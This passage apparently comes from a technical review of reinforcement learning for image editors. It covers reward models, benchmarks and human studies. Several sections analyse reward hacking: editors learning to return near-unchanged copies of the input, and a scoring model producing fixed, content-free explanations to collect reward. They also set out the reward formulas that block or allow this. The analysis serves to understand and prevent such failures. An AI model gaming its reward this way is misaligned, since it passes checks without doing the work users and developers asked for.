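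A judge's bias can also differ between tasks. *ReasonEdit* (2026) found that a judge trained to explain its scores rated certain editing tasks too low compared with people, and used human ratings to correct this. If a judge gives nearly every portrait retouch a zero, its scores can't show an improvement in portraits.

The papers differ in how closely the reward resembles the grader.

| Reward used in training | Grader | What they share |
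|---|---|---|
| EditScore | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1's labels and the VIEScore criteria |
| HP-Scorer, run on Qwen3-VL-32B | GPT-4o on RealPref-Bench | The scoring prompts |
| Edit-R1 from the UniWorld team, with an unmodified 32-billion-parameter model | GPT-4.1 on ImgEdit-Bench | Neither the model nor the prompt |
| Edit-R1 from Guo and colleagues, with a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL | GPT-4.1 on GEdit-Bench | Neither the model nor the prompt |

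For HP-Edit, this overlap matters most when comparing scoring prompts. The editor trained with task-specific prompts beat the one trained with a basic prompt by 0.09 points, but the benchmark also used the task-specific prompts, so part of the lead may come from that match.

### What other measures found

Grading with a different model can expose problems that the reward missed. Guo and colleagues trained Kontext with several rewards and had GPT-4.1 grade the results on GEdit-Bench. In the table, reward models labeled "fine-tuned" went through only the first training stage, and those labeled "with preferences" also went through the second, which used human choices.

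| Reward | Semantic consistency | Visual quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 | 7.25 | 5.77 |
| Seed-1.5-VL | 6.74 | 6.44 | 6.03 |
| 3B, fine-tuned | 6.52 | 6.26 | 5.63 |
| 3B, with preferences | 6.67 | 7.09 | 6.10 |
| 7B, fine-tuned | 6.81 | 7.25 | 6.20 |
| 7B, with preferences | 6.86 | 7.20 | 6.24 |

Training with Seed-1.5-VL raised semantic consistency but lowered visual quality by 0.81 points. The 3-billion-parameter reward without human preferences lowered visual quality slightly more and left the editor worse overall than before training. A test graded by the training reward could have missed this. The two 7-billion-parameter rewards avoided the problem, and the gain of about 0.45 points is more convincing because GPT-4.1 did not score the edits during training.

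A second vision-language model is still not fully independent, because it may overlook the same small unwanted changes as the first.

Measures that don't involve a language model avoid this particular weakness. Li, Wang and colleagues used three of them on DreamBench++, which tests whether a model can follow a prompt while keeping a given subject or style. DINO-I and CLIP-I measure similarity to the source, as on EmuEdit, and CLIP-T measures the match with the prompt. The benchmark's own scores for preservation and prompt following come from GPT-4o.

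| Measure | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-I | 0.504 | 0.509 | +1.0% |
| CLIP-I | 0.749 | 0.755 | +0.8% |
| CLIP-T | 0.346 | 0.349 | +0.9% |
| Preservation score | 0.617 | 0.654 | +6.0% |
| Prompt-following score | 0.932 | 0.963 | +3.3% |

All five measures improved, so the editor didn't stay closer to the source by following the prompt less closely. But the three similarity measures improved only slightly, and the paper gives no margin of error for them. The percentages come from different scales, so a smaller percentage doesn't necessarily mean a smaller improvement. The similarity measures are therefore weak evidence of the gain and can't confirm its size.

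### What people preferred

The UniWorld team asked people to compare edits from a trained version of Kontext, the original Kontext and the more powerful official [Pro] version, choosing the best separately for instruction following and image quality. People preferred the trained Kontext to the original on both. They also preferred it overall to [Pro] because it followed instructions better, although [Pro] had slightly better image quality. This agrees with the benchmark, where training mostly improved semantic consistency. The paper shows the preferences in a chart but doesn't report how many people took part or how many edits they compared.

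Guo and colleagues asked annotators whether each result from their trained Kontext was better than, as good as or worse than the original editor's. They reported the difference between wins and losses as a share of all comparisons:

(better − worse) / (better + same + worse) = 23.2%

If there were no ties, this would mean that people preferred the trained editor in about 62% of comparisons. If half were ties, it would mean about 37% wins and 13% losses. The paper reports neither the number of ties nor the sample size. With 50 comparisons and no ties, the margin of error on the difference between wins and losses would be about 27 percentage points, so the result could be due to chance. With 500, it would be about 9 points, and the preference would be clear. Guo and colleagues did not report a human comparison for Qwen-Image-Edit, whose benchmark score barely changed.

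In HP-Edit's human study, five annotators rated edits from RealPref-Bench on the same 0–5 scale that HP-Scorer uses, covering both instruction following and image quality. Their average rating rose from 4.34 for Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 to 4.55 for the trained version. This 0.22-point gain is close to the 0.20-point gain in GPT-4o's scores, so the automatic score doesn't seem to have exaggerated the improvement.

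The certainty of that result depends on how many ratings each editor received. Li, Wang and colleagues mention "over 1k editing pairs" in a study of nine editors, which could mean about 1,000 edits per editor or about 1,000 in total. Assuming the ratings had a standard deviation of 1 point, the margin of error for the difference would be about 0.09 points in the first case and about 0.26 in the second, which is larger than the gain.

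The annotators' ratings of the other editors were also broadly similar to HP-Scorer's, although HP-Scorer rated Kontext 0.25 points higher. On a separate set of edits from GEdit-Bench, HP-Scorer's scores correlated at 0.89 with human ratings. This is high, but training requires ranking several good attempts at the same edit, which is harder than separating good edits from failures.

None of the three studies asked people to rate separately how well the edits preserved the rest of the image, although Step1X-Edit's user study suggested that people care about this. People who look mainly at an edited car, for example, may not notice that a bicycle behind it has vanished.

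Larger human evaluations are possible. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) cites 10,000 human evaluations for DDRL, a method that keeps a generative model close to real data during reinforcement learning. The 2023 HIVE study reported how many comparisons and voters it had, which makes its results easier to assess than those of most newer studies.

### Reinforcement learning in released editors

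Some developers use reinforcement learning to train the editors they release. The UniWorld team published its trained models. It credits Skywork UniPic 2.0, an open system from 2025, with the first use of Flow-GRPO for image editing. UniPic 2.0 scored 7.10 on GEdit-Bench in the UniWorld team's comparison and 6.41 in Guo and colleagues' comparison. Neither comparison includes the system before its reinforcement learning stage, so they don't show how much that stage helped.

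According to Guo and colleagues, other systems such as ByteEdit (2024) and OneReward (2025) used gradients from a reward model, and DreamFuse (2025) used direct preference optimization. They also cite Seedream 2.0, Seedream 3.0 and Qwen-Image as text-to-image models trained on human feedback, but that doesn't establish that their developers used such training for editing.

If Luo and colleagues are right that Qwen-Image-Edit's developers had already trained it further after supervised fine-tuning, its "before" scores include part of the benefit of such training. The reported gains of 0.05 and 0.22 points on GEdit-Bench would then measure only what another round added.

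## How do editors learn to exploit a reward, and which reward formulas prevent it?

An editor's reward can rise during training while its edits get worse. The clearest example is the near-unchanged output, an edited image that is almost a copy of the source. Zhao and colleagues described this problem in March 2026, after training Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 with their FIRM reward model, which scores instruction following and preservation separately. Their first reward was the plain average of the two scores:

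reward = 0.5 × preservation + 0.5 × instruction following

The editor ended up returning its input almost unchanged. Zhao and colleagues explain that preservation scores are much easier to raise than instruction-following scores. One likely reason is that staying close to the source improves preservation on every request, whereas following instructions takes different skills for different requests, such as recoloring a car or removing a hat. *ThinkRL-Edit* (2026) similarly warns that an unchanged image can score very high on consistency and that weighted sums of several rewards often lead to trivial solutions.

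### When a copy scores higher than an edit

Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1, and an editor returns three results for "make the car red". The scores are invented, but they show how much the reward depends on the formula.

| Result | Instruction following | Preservation | Equal weights | Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 | FIRM's final formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the source | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
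| Red car, altered street | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Pale red car, badly altered street | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

With equal weights, the copy scores higher than both real edits. Zhao and colleagues then raised the weight of instruction following to 0.6 and lowered that of preservation to 0.4. In the example, the first edit now scores higher than the copy, but the second still scores lower.

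For any weighted sum, let f be an edit's instruction following, p its preservation and w the weight of instruction following. A perfect copy scores higher than the edit whenever:

f / (1 − p) < (1 − w) / w

The left side is the instruction following gained per point of preservation lost, which is 0.86 for the first edit and 0.63 for the second. The right side is 1 with equal weights and 0.67 when w is 0.6. A larger w lowers this threshold, but some poor edits will still fall below it unless w is 1, when preservation no longer counts.

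### Why training drifts towards copies

Policy optimization compares each attempt with the others in its group, so a copy only has to outscore the editor's other attempts at the same request. The next table adds a fourth attempt, in which the car is well painted but the street is almost unrecognizable (0.7 for instruction following, 0.1 for preservation).

| Attempt | Reward, equal weights | Advantage | Reward, FIRM's formula | Advantage |
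|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the source | 0.50 | 1.34 | 0 | −1.69 |
| Red car, altered street | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Pale red car, badly altered street | 0.35 | −1.34 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Well-painted car, unrecognizable street | 0.40 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 0.79 |

With equal weights, the copy has the highest advantage, so the update makes copies more likely. Suppose the next group contains two copies and the first two edits from the table. The group's mean reward is 0.45, so the better edit has an advantage of 0 and training no longer encourages it, while each copy has an advantage of 0.82. If every attempt eventually becomes a copy, all the rewards are equal, so every advantage is 0 and the rewards do nothing to move the editor back toward editing.

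This example uses poor edits, but Zhao and colleagues started with a strong editor. On FIRM's scale of 1 to 5, a copy of the source should get 1 for instruction following and 5 for preservation. An edit that gets 3 for both has the same total, and most of this editor's attempts should score higher. The drift toward copying may therefore have begun with good edits. If every attempt paints the car properly, the attempts differ only in preservation, and training favors the one closest to the source. Over many requests, the editor could learn to change less, until the requested edits themselves become weaker. The paper doesn't report which requests first led the editor to copy the source.

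### Making preservation a bonus

Zhao and colleagues solved the problem by multiplying the scores instead of only adding them:

reward = instruction following × (0.6 + 0.4 × preservation)

This formula is called Consistency-Modulated Execution. An edit gets a base reward for following the instruction, and preservation adds a bonus only if that base is above zero. An unedited copy of the input image gets no base reward, so it scores zero even though it preserves the image perfectly.

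This assumes that the lowest score becomes 0. Zhao and colleagues convert scores from 1–5 to 0–1 but don't specify how. If they divide by 5, a copy gets 0.2 for instruction following and a reward of 0.2, which is still lower than the reward of 0.46 for an edit with scores of 3 and 2.

The researchers trained the editor with each formula, using DiffusionNFT and the same reward model.

| Reward formula | Semantic consistency | Visual quality | GEdit-Bench overall | ImgEdit-Bench |
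|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 8.15 | 7.86 | 7.54 | 4.35 |
| Equal weights | 0.94 | 8.71 | 1.06 | 2.17 |
| 0.6 for instruction following, 0.4 for preservation | 6.78 | 8.25 | 6.51 | 3.73 |
| FIRM's final formula | 8.25 | 8.20 | 7.84 | 4.42 |

The editor that copied its input had by far the highest visual quality, because a copy of a good photo still looks good. Its semantic consistency was almost 0, because GEdit-Bench gives an unedited image no credit for preservation.

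According to the paper, changing the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 only "slightly mitigated" the problem, but the benchmark score rose by much more than that suggests, from 1.06 to 6.51. Training with this reward still left the editor about a point below its score before training.

The paper's main text attributes this remaining loss to continued copying, while an appendix reports that the editor now preserved too little of the original image. The semantic consistency score can't show which explanation is right, because it falls both when an edit is missing and when an editor changes too much.

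The formulas suggest that copying was the larger problem. Under the 0.6 and 0.4 weights, a gain of 0.1 in instruction following makes up for a loss of 0.15 in preservation. Under FIRM's final formula, the same gain makes up for a loss of at least 0.15, and of 0.25 when both scores are close to 1. The final formula therefore puts no more relative weight on preservation than the weighted sum does, and usually less, yet it produced a much better editor. The drop in preservation that the appendix describes may only mean that the editor was making real edits again, since the copying editor had preserved almost everything.

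### What FIRM's editor gained

Zhao and colleagues trained an editor with their final formula and named the result FIRM-Qwen-Edit. They also trained the same editor with two general vision-language models as the reward model.

| Reward model | Semantic consistency | Visual quality | GEdit-Bench overall | ImgEdit-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.15 | 7.86 | 7.54 | 4.35 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.04 | 8.22 | 7.69 | 4.36 |
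| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7.94 | 8.16 | 7.65 | 4.28 |
| FIRM-Edit-8B | 8.25 | 8.20 | 7.84 | 4.42 |

FIRM-Qwen-Edit scored slightly higher on GEdit-Bench than UniWorld's editor trained from the same base model (7.84 against 7.76), but lower on ImgEdit-Bench (4.42 against 4.48). Its training took only 150 steps of 16 samples each, or 2,400 samples in total, while UniWorld's dataset had about 27,000.

Most of the gain on GEdit-Bench is in visual quality, which FIRM's scoring prompts tell the reward model to ignore. With the two general models, visual quality rose while semantic consistency fell. The copying editor showed the same pattern to a much greater degree, so some of the visual quality gain may come from more cautious edits that keep more of the original photo. This is less likely to explain most of FIRM-Qwen-Edit's gain, because its semantic consistency also rose by 0.10 points, but the table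 has only one result per reward model.

### The minimum and the geometric mean

Two simpler formulas also penalize an edit that fails completely on one quality. The minimum is the lower of the two scores, and the geometric mean is the square root of their product. The table compares them with FIRM's formula on invented scores. The "token edit" is a copy with a small red reflection on the car's bumper.

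| Result | Instruction following | Preservation | Minimum | Geometric mean | FIRM's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the source | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Token edit | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Pale red car, badly altered street | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Red car, altered street | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Red car on a different street | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Clean edit | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

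All three formulas reject an exact copy, but only if instruction following has its own score and that score is 0 when nothing has changed. Otherwise, a copy can do well under the same formulas:

- **The scale starts at 1.** A copy with scores of 1 and 5 has a geometric mean of 2.24, which is higher than the 2 of an edit with two scores of 2. The minimum still gives the copy 1, the lowest possible value.
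- **One score covers both qualities.** If a grader averages instruction following and preservation into one score, a copy gets 0.5 for it. With a visual quality of 1, the geometric mean is 0.71 and the minimum is 0.5.
- **No score covers instruction following.** If the reward combines only preservation and visual quality, an exact copy gets full marks under every formula.

The VIEScore formula avoids all three problems because a copy scores 0 for edit success, which makes the whole score 0. CheckDistill's formula has the second problem because the first factor in its product is a weighted sum that includes preservation.

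The formulas differ more on edits that change too much. FIRM's formula gives 0.60 to a perfect red car on a completely different street, while the minimum and the geometric mean both give it 0. That 0.60 is higher than FIRM's score for the red car in the altered street. An editor that is bad at preserving scenes could exploit this by concentrating on the requested change.

The minimum has a different weakness. If preservation is 0.3 for every attempt in a group, every attempt that scores above 0.3 on instruction following gets the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor a fully painted car over a half-painted one. The geometric mean and FIRM's formula both give the fully painted car a higher reward.

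FIRM's ablation includes neither alternative, so we don't know whether they would have worked better with the same editor. There is indirect evidence for the geometric mean, which is the formula VIEScore uses. When Luo and colleagues trained OmniGen2 with EditScore, which uses the same formula, the editor's semantic consistency rose, which would not have happened if the editor had started copying its input.

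*VibeEdit* (2026) uses a penalty to enforce preservation instead. Its reward averages a vision-language model's yes-or-no checks of an edit, then applies a penalty if the pixels outside the edited region have changed too much. An unedited copy of the input avoids the penalty but earns no extra reward for being identical. However, one of the checks is whether the edited region looks natural, and a copy can pass that easily.

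### What a product still lets through

An editor could get around a formula that rejects exact copies by making a tiny edit, such as the small red reflection on the bumper. The geometric mean gives this edit the same reward as the pale red car, because a square root rises steeply near 0. FIRM's formula gives it less than a third of the pale red car's reward.

When a request is hard, a token edit can still earn more than a serious attempt under FIRM's formula. FIRM's scoring prompt gives a vague attempt at the instruction 2 out of 5, which becomes 0.25 if the 1-to-5 scale is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the editor's serious attempts also score 0.25 for instruction following and lower preservation to 0.5, their reward is 0.20. A token edit that preserves everything else gets 0.25, so training would favor the smallest change that the reward model detects.

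A product also depends heavily on an accurate instruction-following score. If the reward model mistakenly gives an unchanged photo a perfect instruction-following score, the copy earns a reward of 1, more than almost any real edit, because its preservation score is also perfect. If the reward model makes this mistake on a fraction q of copies and correctly gives the rest 0, the average reward for copying is q. Copying would then earn more on average than the red car in the altered street, which earns 0.43, if q were above 0.43.

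That error rate is high for "make the car red", but some requests are much harder to check. If the instruction is "make the sky a little bluer" and the sky is already blue, a reward model that relies mainly on the edited image could accept an unchanged copy of the source. *SpatialReward* (2026) gives a related example with the instruction "Change the fabric to silk". The fabric did change, but a reward model that neglected the source image approved the edit despite small inconsistencies with the original.

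A reward model can also score a good edit too low, as when EditScore gave a subtle portrait retouch a 0. An editor trained on such scores could learn that subtle retouches get no reward and exaggerate them until the reward model detects the change.

*Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (2026) gives an editor separate rewards for making requested changes and for avoiding unrequested ones. Its method, ARRO, raised FLUX.1 Kontext's average EditScore from 5.21 to 5.88 across four benchmarks and reduced pixel changes outside the target area by 8.4%. Copying the input image would reduce pixel changes but not raise EditScore, so the two results suggest that the editor made more precise edits. The paper still warns that editors could exploit an imperfect judge during training.

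### A similarity reward for product photos

Copying can also result from a reward that measures only similarity. In *ProductConsistency*, Khanna, Yadav and Singh (2026) trained editors to place products in advertising scenes. For example, an editor might have to show a bottle on a bathroom shelf in soft light, changing the surroundings but preserving the bottle's shape, logo and label text.

OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 generated 2,002 images of fictional products with readable labels. An editor then made five attempts to place each product on a supermarket shelf. The 869 products whose results varied widely in EditReward score or label text accuracy went into the set for reinforcement learning. Comparing attempts is most useful for products like these, which the editor sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. The other 1,133 products went into the set for supervised fine-tuning.

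One reward tested was segmented visual similarity. Two vision models cut the product out of the source and edited images, a third turns each cutout into a vector, and the reward is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. This ignores the background, so an editor can change the scene without losing reward. But it also doesn't measure whether the scene has changed, so an exact copy of the source image gets the maximum reward of 1.

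Khanna and colleagues proposed a cyclic consistency reward as an alternative. It compares descriptions of the product instead of pictures:

1. A language model writes a detailed description of a product, and an image generator turns it into the source photo.
2. The editor places the product in a new scene.
3. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL writes a caption for the product in the center of the edited image.
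4. A text encoder turns the original description and the new caption into vectors, and the reward is their cosine similarity.

A second reward checks the label's text. Software reads each word in the edited image, finds the closest word on the original label, and divides the number of differing characters by the original word's length. Reading "FRESK" instead of "FRESH" adds an error of 0.2. An image's total error is the sum over all matched words, so an error of 1 roughly equals one completely wrong word.

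The table shows the results for Qwen-Image-Edit-2511. All three trained versions first went through supervised fine-tuning on product photos. DINO similarity compares the product in the two images, and GPT-5.1 gave the last four scores, each out of 10.

| Reward | Label error | DINO similarity | Product consistency | Text fidelity | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.07 | 0.708 | 8.46 | 7.60 | 8.25 | 8.10 |
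| EditReward | 0.28 | 0.781 | 8.76 | 8.95 | 8.31 | 8.68 |
| Segmented similarity | 0.21 | 0.880 | 9.09 | 9.21 | 5.39 | 7.90 |
| Cyclic consistency | 0.21 | 0.799 | 8.89 | 8.89 | 8.34 | 8.71 |

Khanna and colleagues found that the editor trained on segmented similarity reproduced the input instead of making the requested edit. It nonetheless had the best label accuracy and DINO similarity, and GPT-5.1 gave it the highest marks for product consistency and text fidelity. The problem showed only in the aesthetics mark, which also covers instruction following.

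Much of this failure does not show in the overall score because that score is the plain average of the other three marks. The copying editor's overall score is only 0.20 points below the untrained one's, while the lowest of the three marks falls from 7.60 to 5.39. A separate mark for instruction following would probably have fallen even further.

The cyclic reward is more resistant to copying, but the reason isn't obvious from its formula. A copy of the source photo would leave the product's description and label unchanged, so it should score close to the maximum on both. Copying may offer little advantage because a correct edit scores almost as well. A caption such as "a frosted white bottle with gold lettering" fits the bottle in either scene. By contrast, a visual comparison also responds to new light, shadows and viewing angles, which makes an exact copy the safest way to raise the score.

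If this explanation is right, the cyclic reward could still fail with more training or a more detailed caption. EditReward guards more directly against unchanged images, because annotators gave them low marks for instruction following. It produced almost the same overall score as the cyclic reward (8.68 against 8.71) and slightly higher text fidelity, but the cyclic reward did better on label error and DINO similarity.

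The label reward may also have a loophole. As the paper defines it, the error counts only matched words, so removing a word from the label completely doesn't raise it. An editor could therefore learn to leave out difficult words, although the caption might reveal that some were missing.

Most of the improvement with the cyclic reward came from reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the label error from 1.07 to 0.78, and reinforcement learning then reduced it to 0.21. FLUX.1 Kontext, which started with an error of only 0.15, improved to 0.12. The test used 870 requests for synthetic products, mostly seen from the front and with straight text. Khanna and colleagues also show three edits of real products, and in one of them the trained editor still couldn't reproduce the label accurately.

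### Artifacts in text-to-image training

The most systematic study of reward hacking in image generation tested text-to-image models, not editors. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained Janus-Pro with several rewards and tracked how other measures of quality changed.

Each reward biased the model differently. Training on HPS, a model of human preferences, led to vivid, oversaturated pictures. Training on Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present, led to simple scenes with the objects in the center. With every reward, the model also produced structural artifacts such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

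Hong and colleagues then tested whether reward models detect such faults. They collected 202 pairs of images for the same prompt, one with artifacts and one without. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, just over half. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, because it still recognizes distorted objects, such as a bent tennis racket.

The proposed solution, ArtifactReward, prompts the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. The reward is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Instead of retraining the model, the researchers automatically improved the question's wording using about 200 labeled images. ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in about 80% of the pairs.

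The next table shows realism scores from GPT-4o on a text-to-image benchmark for the 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro.

| Reward | Realism | Realism with ArtifactReward added |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Object detector | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| Model that checks the match with the prompt | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and object detector | 0.570 | 0.647 |
| T2I-R1, a combination of four rewards | 0.593 | 0.645 |

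Training on HPS or the object detector alone made the pictures less realistic, but training on both made them slightly more realistic than before training. Adding ArtifactReward improved realism in every case. It also lowered the aesthetic score in most cases, probably because HPS and similar rewards encourage exaggerated colors, which also raise the aesthetic score.

GPT-4o rated the smaller, 1-billion-parameter model's images as more realistic after training with any of the rewards, even without ArtifactReward. Artifacts may have been just as common in its images, but the untrained model scored so low on realism (0.355) that training still improved the images overall.

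Zhao and colleagues found another exploit in their own text-to-image experiments. They first rewarded only instruction following, and when a short prompt named just an object, the model learned to draw a black silhouette of it. They fixed this with a formula like the one for editing, in which visual quality adds a bonus to instruction following. FIRM's editing reward has no visual quality term, but the trained editor's visual quality score rose anyway, which suggests that the editor didn't learn to exploit the omission.

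### A scorer that stopped reasoning

The models that score edits can exploit rewards too. Qu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train IE-Critic-R1, which explains its judgment of an edit before giving a score from 1 to 5. They rewarded it for correct formatting and for accuracy. The accuracy reward fell linearly from 1, when the score exactly matched the average human rating, to 0.05, when it was off by one point or more.

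Neither part depended on the quality of the explanation. When Qu and colleagues started reinforcement learning directly from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the accuracy reward rose, but the model wrote short, fixed explanations unrelated to the image. In one example from a set of text-to-image ratings, it stated only that judging an image involves looking at detail, realism and composition, then gave its score. The problem was less common with edits, which Qu and colleagues say is because judging an edit requires more reasoning.

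Fine-tuning the model beforehand on explanations written by GPT-4o prevented this. The table shows the correlation with human ratings of edits, averaged over two standard measures.

| Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.794 |
| Explanations with scores | 0.803 | 0.845 |
| Explanations with scores, mixed with scores alone | 0.830 | 0.866 |

A model fine-tuned only to give scores, with no explanations or reinforcement learning, reached 0.821, which is better than reinforcement learning without a supervised start. With the mixed data, explanations grew to about 400 tokens during reinforcement learning, but they shrank from 374 to 337 tokens when all the fine-tuning examples had explanations. Longer explanations aren't necessarily more accurate, and the reward still doesn't depend on whether they are true.

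### Drift penalties and combined rewards

A drift penalty, such as the KL terms in HIVE and Flow-GRPO, limits how far a model can exploit a reward but doesn't correct the reward itself. With HIVE's penalty, the best possible editor reweights the original editor's outputs by e^(reward/η), where a larger η means a stronger penalty.

Suppose the original editor copies the photo in 5% of its attempts and otherwise returns the red car in the altered street. With equal weights, the copy's reward is higher by 0.05. If η is 0.05, the odds of copying increase by a factor of e, and the share of copies rises to about 13%. If η is 0.01, the odds increase by a factor of e⁵, and the share rises to 89%. Under FIRM's formula, the copy's reward is lower by 0.43, so copies become rarer at any strength of the penalty.

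A strong penalty therefore limits the damage from a bad reward, but also limits what the editor can learn from a good one. FIRM's ablation doesn't vary this penalty, so it doesn't show how much one would have reduced copying. Qu and colleagues set the penalty to zero because their scorer performed better that way, and relied on supervised fine-tuning to prevent fixed phrases.

Combining rewards helps only if at least one of them gives the exploit a low score and the formula doesn't let the other scores offset it. HPS and the object detector partly corrected each other's biases, but neither reliably recognized structural artifacts, so the artifacts remained until Hong and colleagues added a reward that recognized them. For product photos, a copy satisfies both the similarity reward and the label reward. In FIRM's first formula, copies scored low on instruction following, but their high preservation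 scores offset this.

Researchers have also tried to prevent reward hacking without changing the reward. Liu and colleagues' survey of GRPO methods for image and video generation describes CPS, which is based on the idea that the sampler causes the problem, and GDRO, which trains entirely on images collected beforehand. In an offline method such as GDRO, the reward model never scores new outputs, so training can neither reinforce nor penalize an exploit that first appears during training.

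## Can preservation be judged and rewarded region by region?

A single reward for a whole picture doesn't show which part of the picture earned it. Suppose one attempt at "make the car red" paints the car well but removes a bicycle from the pavement, while another keeps the street intact but paints only half the car. Both might get a reward of 0.5. Flow-GRPO then applies one advantage to every part of each picture, so it treats the well-painted car and the missing bicycle alike. *SpatialFlow-GRPO* (Yang, Long and colleagues, 2026) calls this the spatial uniformity assumption.

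The reward itself can also be wrong, because general vision-language models often miss a changed face or marking outside the edited area. Some researchers have therefore built reward models that compare matching regions of the two images. Others have changed the training algorithm so that the scores for the car and the street each mainly affect their own region.

### Reward models that compare matching regions

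The reward model in *SpatialReward* receives the source image, the edited image and the instruction. It first predicts boxes around the edited objects, then writes its reasoning, which must refer to each box and to the whole picture, and scores instruction following and preservation from 0 to 25. The box around the red car could help the model detect a changed number plate. The bicycle is outside the box, so the model can detect that it has disappeared only when it checks the whole picture.

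The model is a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B. Its 260,000 training examples include 100,000 from the EditReward collection, with machine-made scores replacing the human ones. A larger Qwen model drew the boxes, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reasoning and scores. The model was then trained with reinforcement learning on 7,000 difficult examples, with Gemini 3.0 Flash grading the consistency of the reasoning.

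On EditReward-Bench (BAAI), SpatialReward picked the edit with better preservation in 67.2% of pairs, compared with 59.4% for EditScore-8B and 66.9% for GPT-5. EditScore-7B reached 72.0% by averaging four runs. SpatialReward was more accurate on overall quality than on preservation, at 80.3%. Before reinforcement learning, adding boxes raised its overall accuracy from 74.3% to 76.1%, and reasoning that referred to the boxes raised it to 77.8%.

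Yang and colleagues provide clearer evidence that region annotations help a reward model judge preservation. They trained their model, SFReward, on the same source data with and without the annotations. The annotations raised its accuracy from 51.4% to 62.1% on preservation, but only from 62.7% to 64.8% on instruction following.

Training OmniGen2 with SpatialReward and Flow-GRPO raised its semantic consistency on GEdit-Bench from 6.88 to 7.64 and its visual quality from 7.38 to 8.01. With EditReward as the reward, the scores were 7.43 and 7.89. These figures don't show how much instruction following and preservation each improved.

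*SpatialReward* shows example images in which the editor trained with EditReward changes unrelated parts of the picture. It attributes this to human annotations that ignored preservation, which is an overstatement, since EditReward's annotators had to count unwanted changes as failures of instruction following. SpatialReward's own formula also leaves some room for copying:

reward = (0.6 × instruction following + 0.4 × preservation)^0.8 × visual quality^0.2

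If all scores run from 0 to 1, an exact copy of the street photo gets 0.4^0.8, or about 0.48. Widespread copying is unlikely in this experiment because semantic consistency rose.

SourceReward, another reward model from 2026, learns from preferences pooled over several judges. *PreserveReward* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it uses attention centered on the edit to assess both instruction following and preservation of the source. Pooling should reduce errors that only one judge makes, but it can't recover a small change that most judges miss. *PreserveReward* doesn't include SourceReward in its comparison of reward models, so it gives no accuracy or editor results for that model.

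### Learning from close-up views

PreserveReward, from a different group than the UniWorld team, scores only preservation. It receives the instruction and the full source and edited images, writes its reasoning, and gives a score from 0 to 25. During training, two teachers receive the instruction and matching close-ups from both images. The joint teacher also receives the full images, while the local teacher does not.

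In the street photo, a close-up might show that the bicycle's frame has changed shape. The full images help the joint teacher judge whether a change is a consequence of the edit, such as a red reflection in the shop window. Both teachers are slowly updated copies of the model in training. They receive the reasoning that the model has just written, and training moves the model's probability for each next word towards a teacher's. The finished model can then apply what it learned from the close-ups without receiving them as input.

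A teacher with a better view can still give a bad score, so Li and colleagues correct the teachers' probabilities using reference scores. They measure the expected squared error as a fraction of the scale:

error = sum over all scores s of p(s) × ((s − reference) / 25)²

Suppose the reference score is 20, and a teacher gives probabilities of 0.5 to 20 and 0.5 to 15. The error is 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02. The correction changes the probabilities as little as possible to reduce the error to 0.01, so it lowers the probability of 15 to 0.25. For each batch, the training procedure also chooses the teacher whose guidance agrees best with the reference scores. If both teachers would make the scores worse, it uses neither.

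The training set has only 12,231 examples, 10,000 of them from EditScore's data. The table shows accuracy on preservation in three benchmarks.

| Reward model | EditReward-Bench (BAAI) | EditReward-Compass | EBench-18K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 39.8% | 39.2% | 56.7% |
| EditScore-7B | 59.1% | 53.2% | 64.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 82.7% | 79.7% | 77.9% |
| PreserveReward-9B | 80.6% | 78.9% | 76.6% |
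| PreserveReward-27B | 84.7% | 84.6% | 80.7% |

Ordinary training on the reference scores raised the smaller model from 39.8% to 67.3% on the first benchmark, which is most of its improvement. The close-ups and the methods for using them added the other 13.3 points. The high accuracy on the other two benchmarks matters more, because the training data didn't come from them.

Li and colleagues then used the preservation scores to train Qwen-Image-2.1 with GRPO. With the 27-billion-parameter reward model, the editor's preservation score rose from 8.86 to 8.99 out of 10 on GEdit-Bench and from 8.83 to 9.02 on GEditBench v2. On KRIS-Bench, which tests edits that require knowledge and reasoning, it rose from 3.67 to 4.07 out of 5. GPT-6.1 Sol graded all of these edits.

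These results measure only preservation, so an editor could achieve them by editing less. The GEdit-Bench prompt partly guards against this, because full marks require a change that is both minimal and effective. But without a separate score for instruction following, we can't tell whether the editor makes the requested changes as well as it did before training.

### Varying the car but not the street

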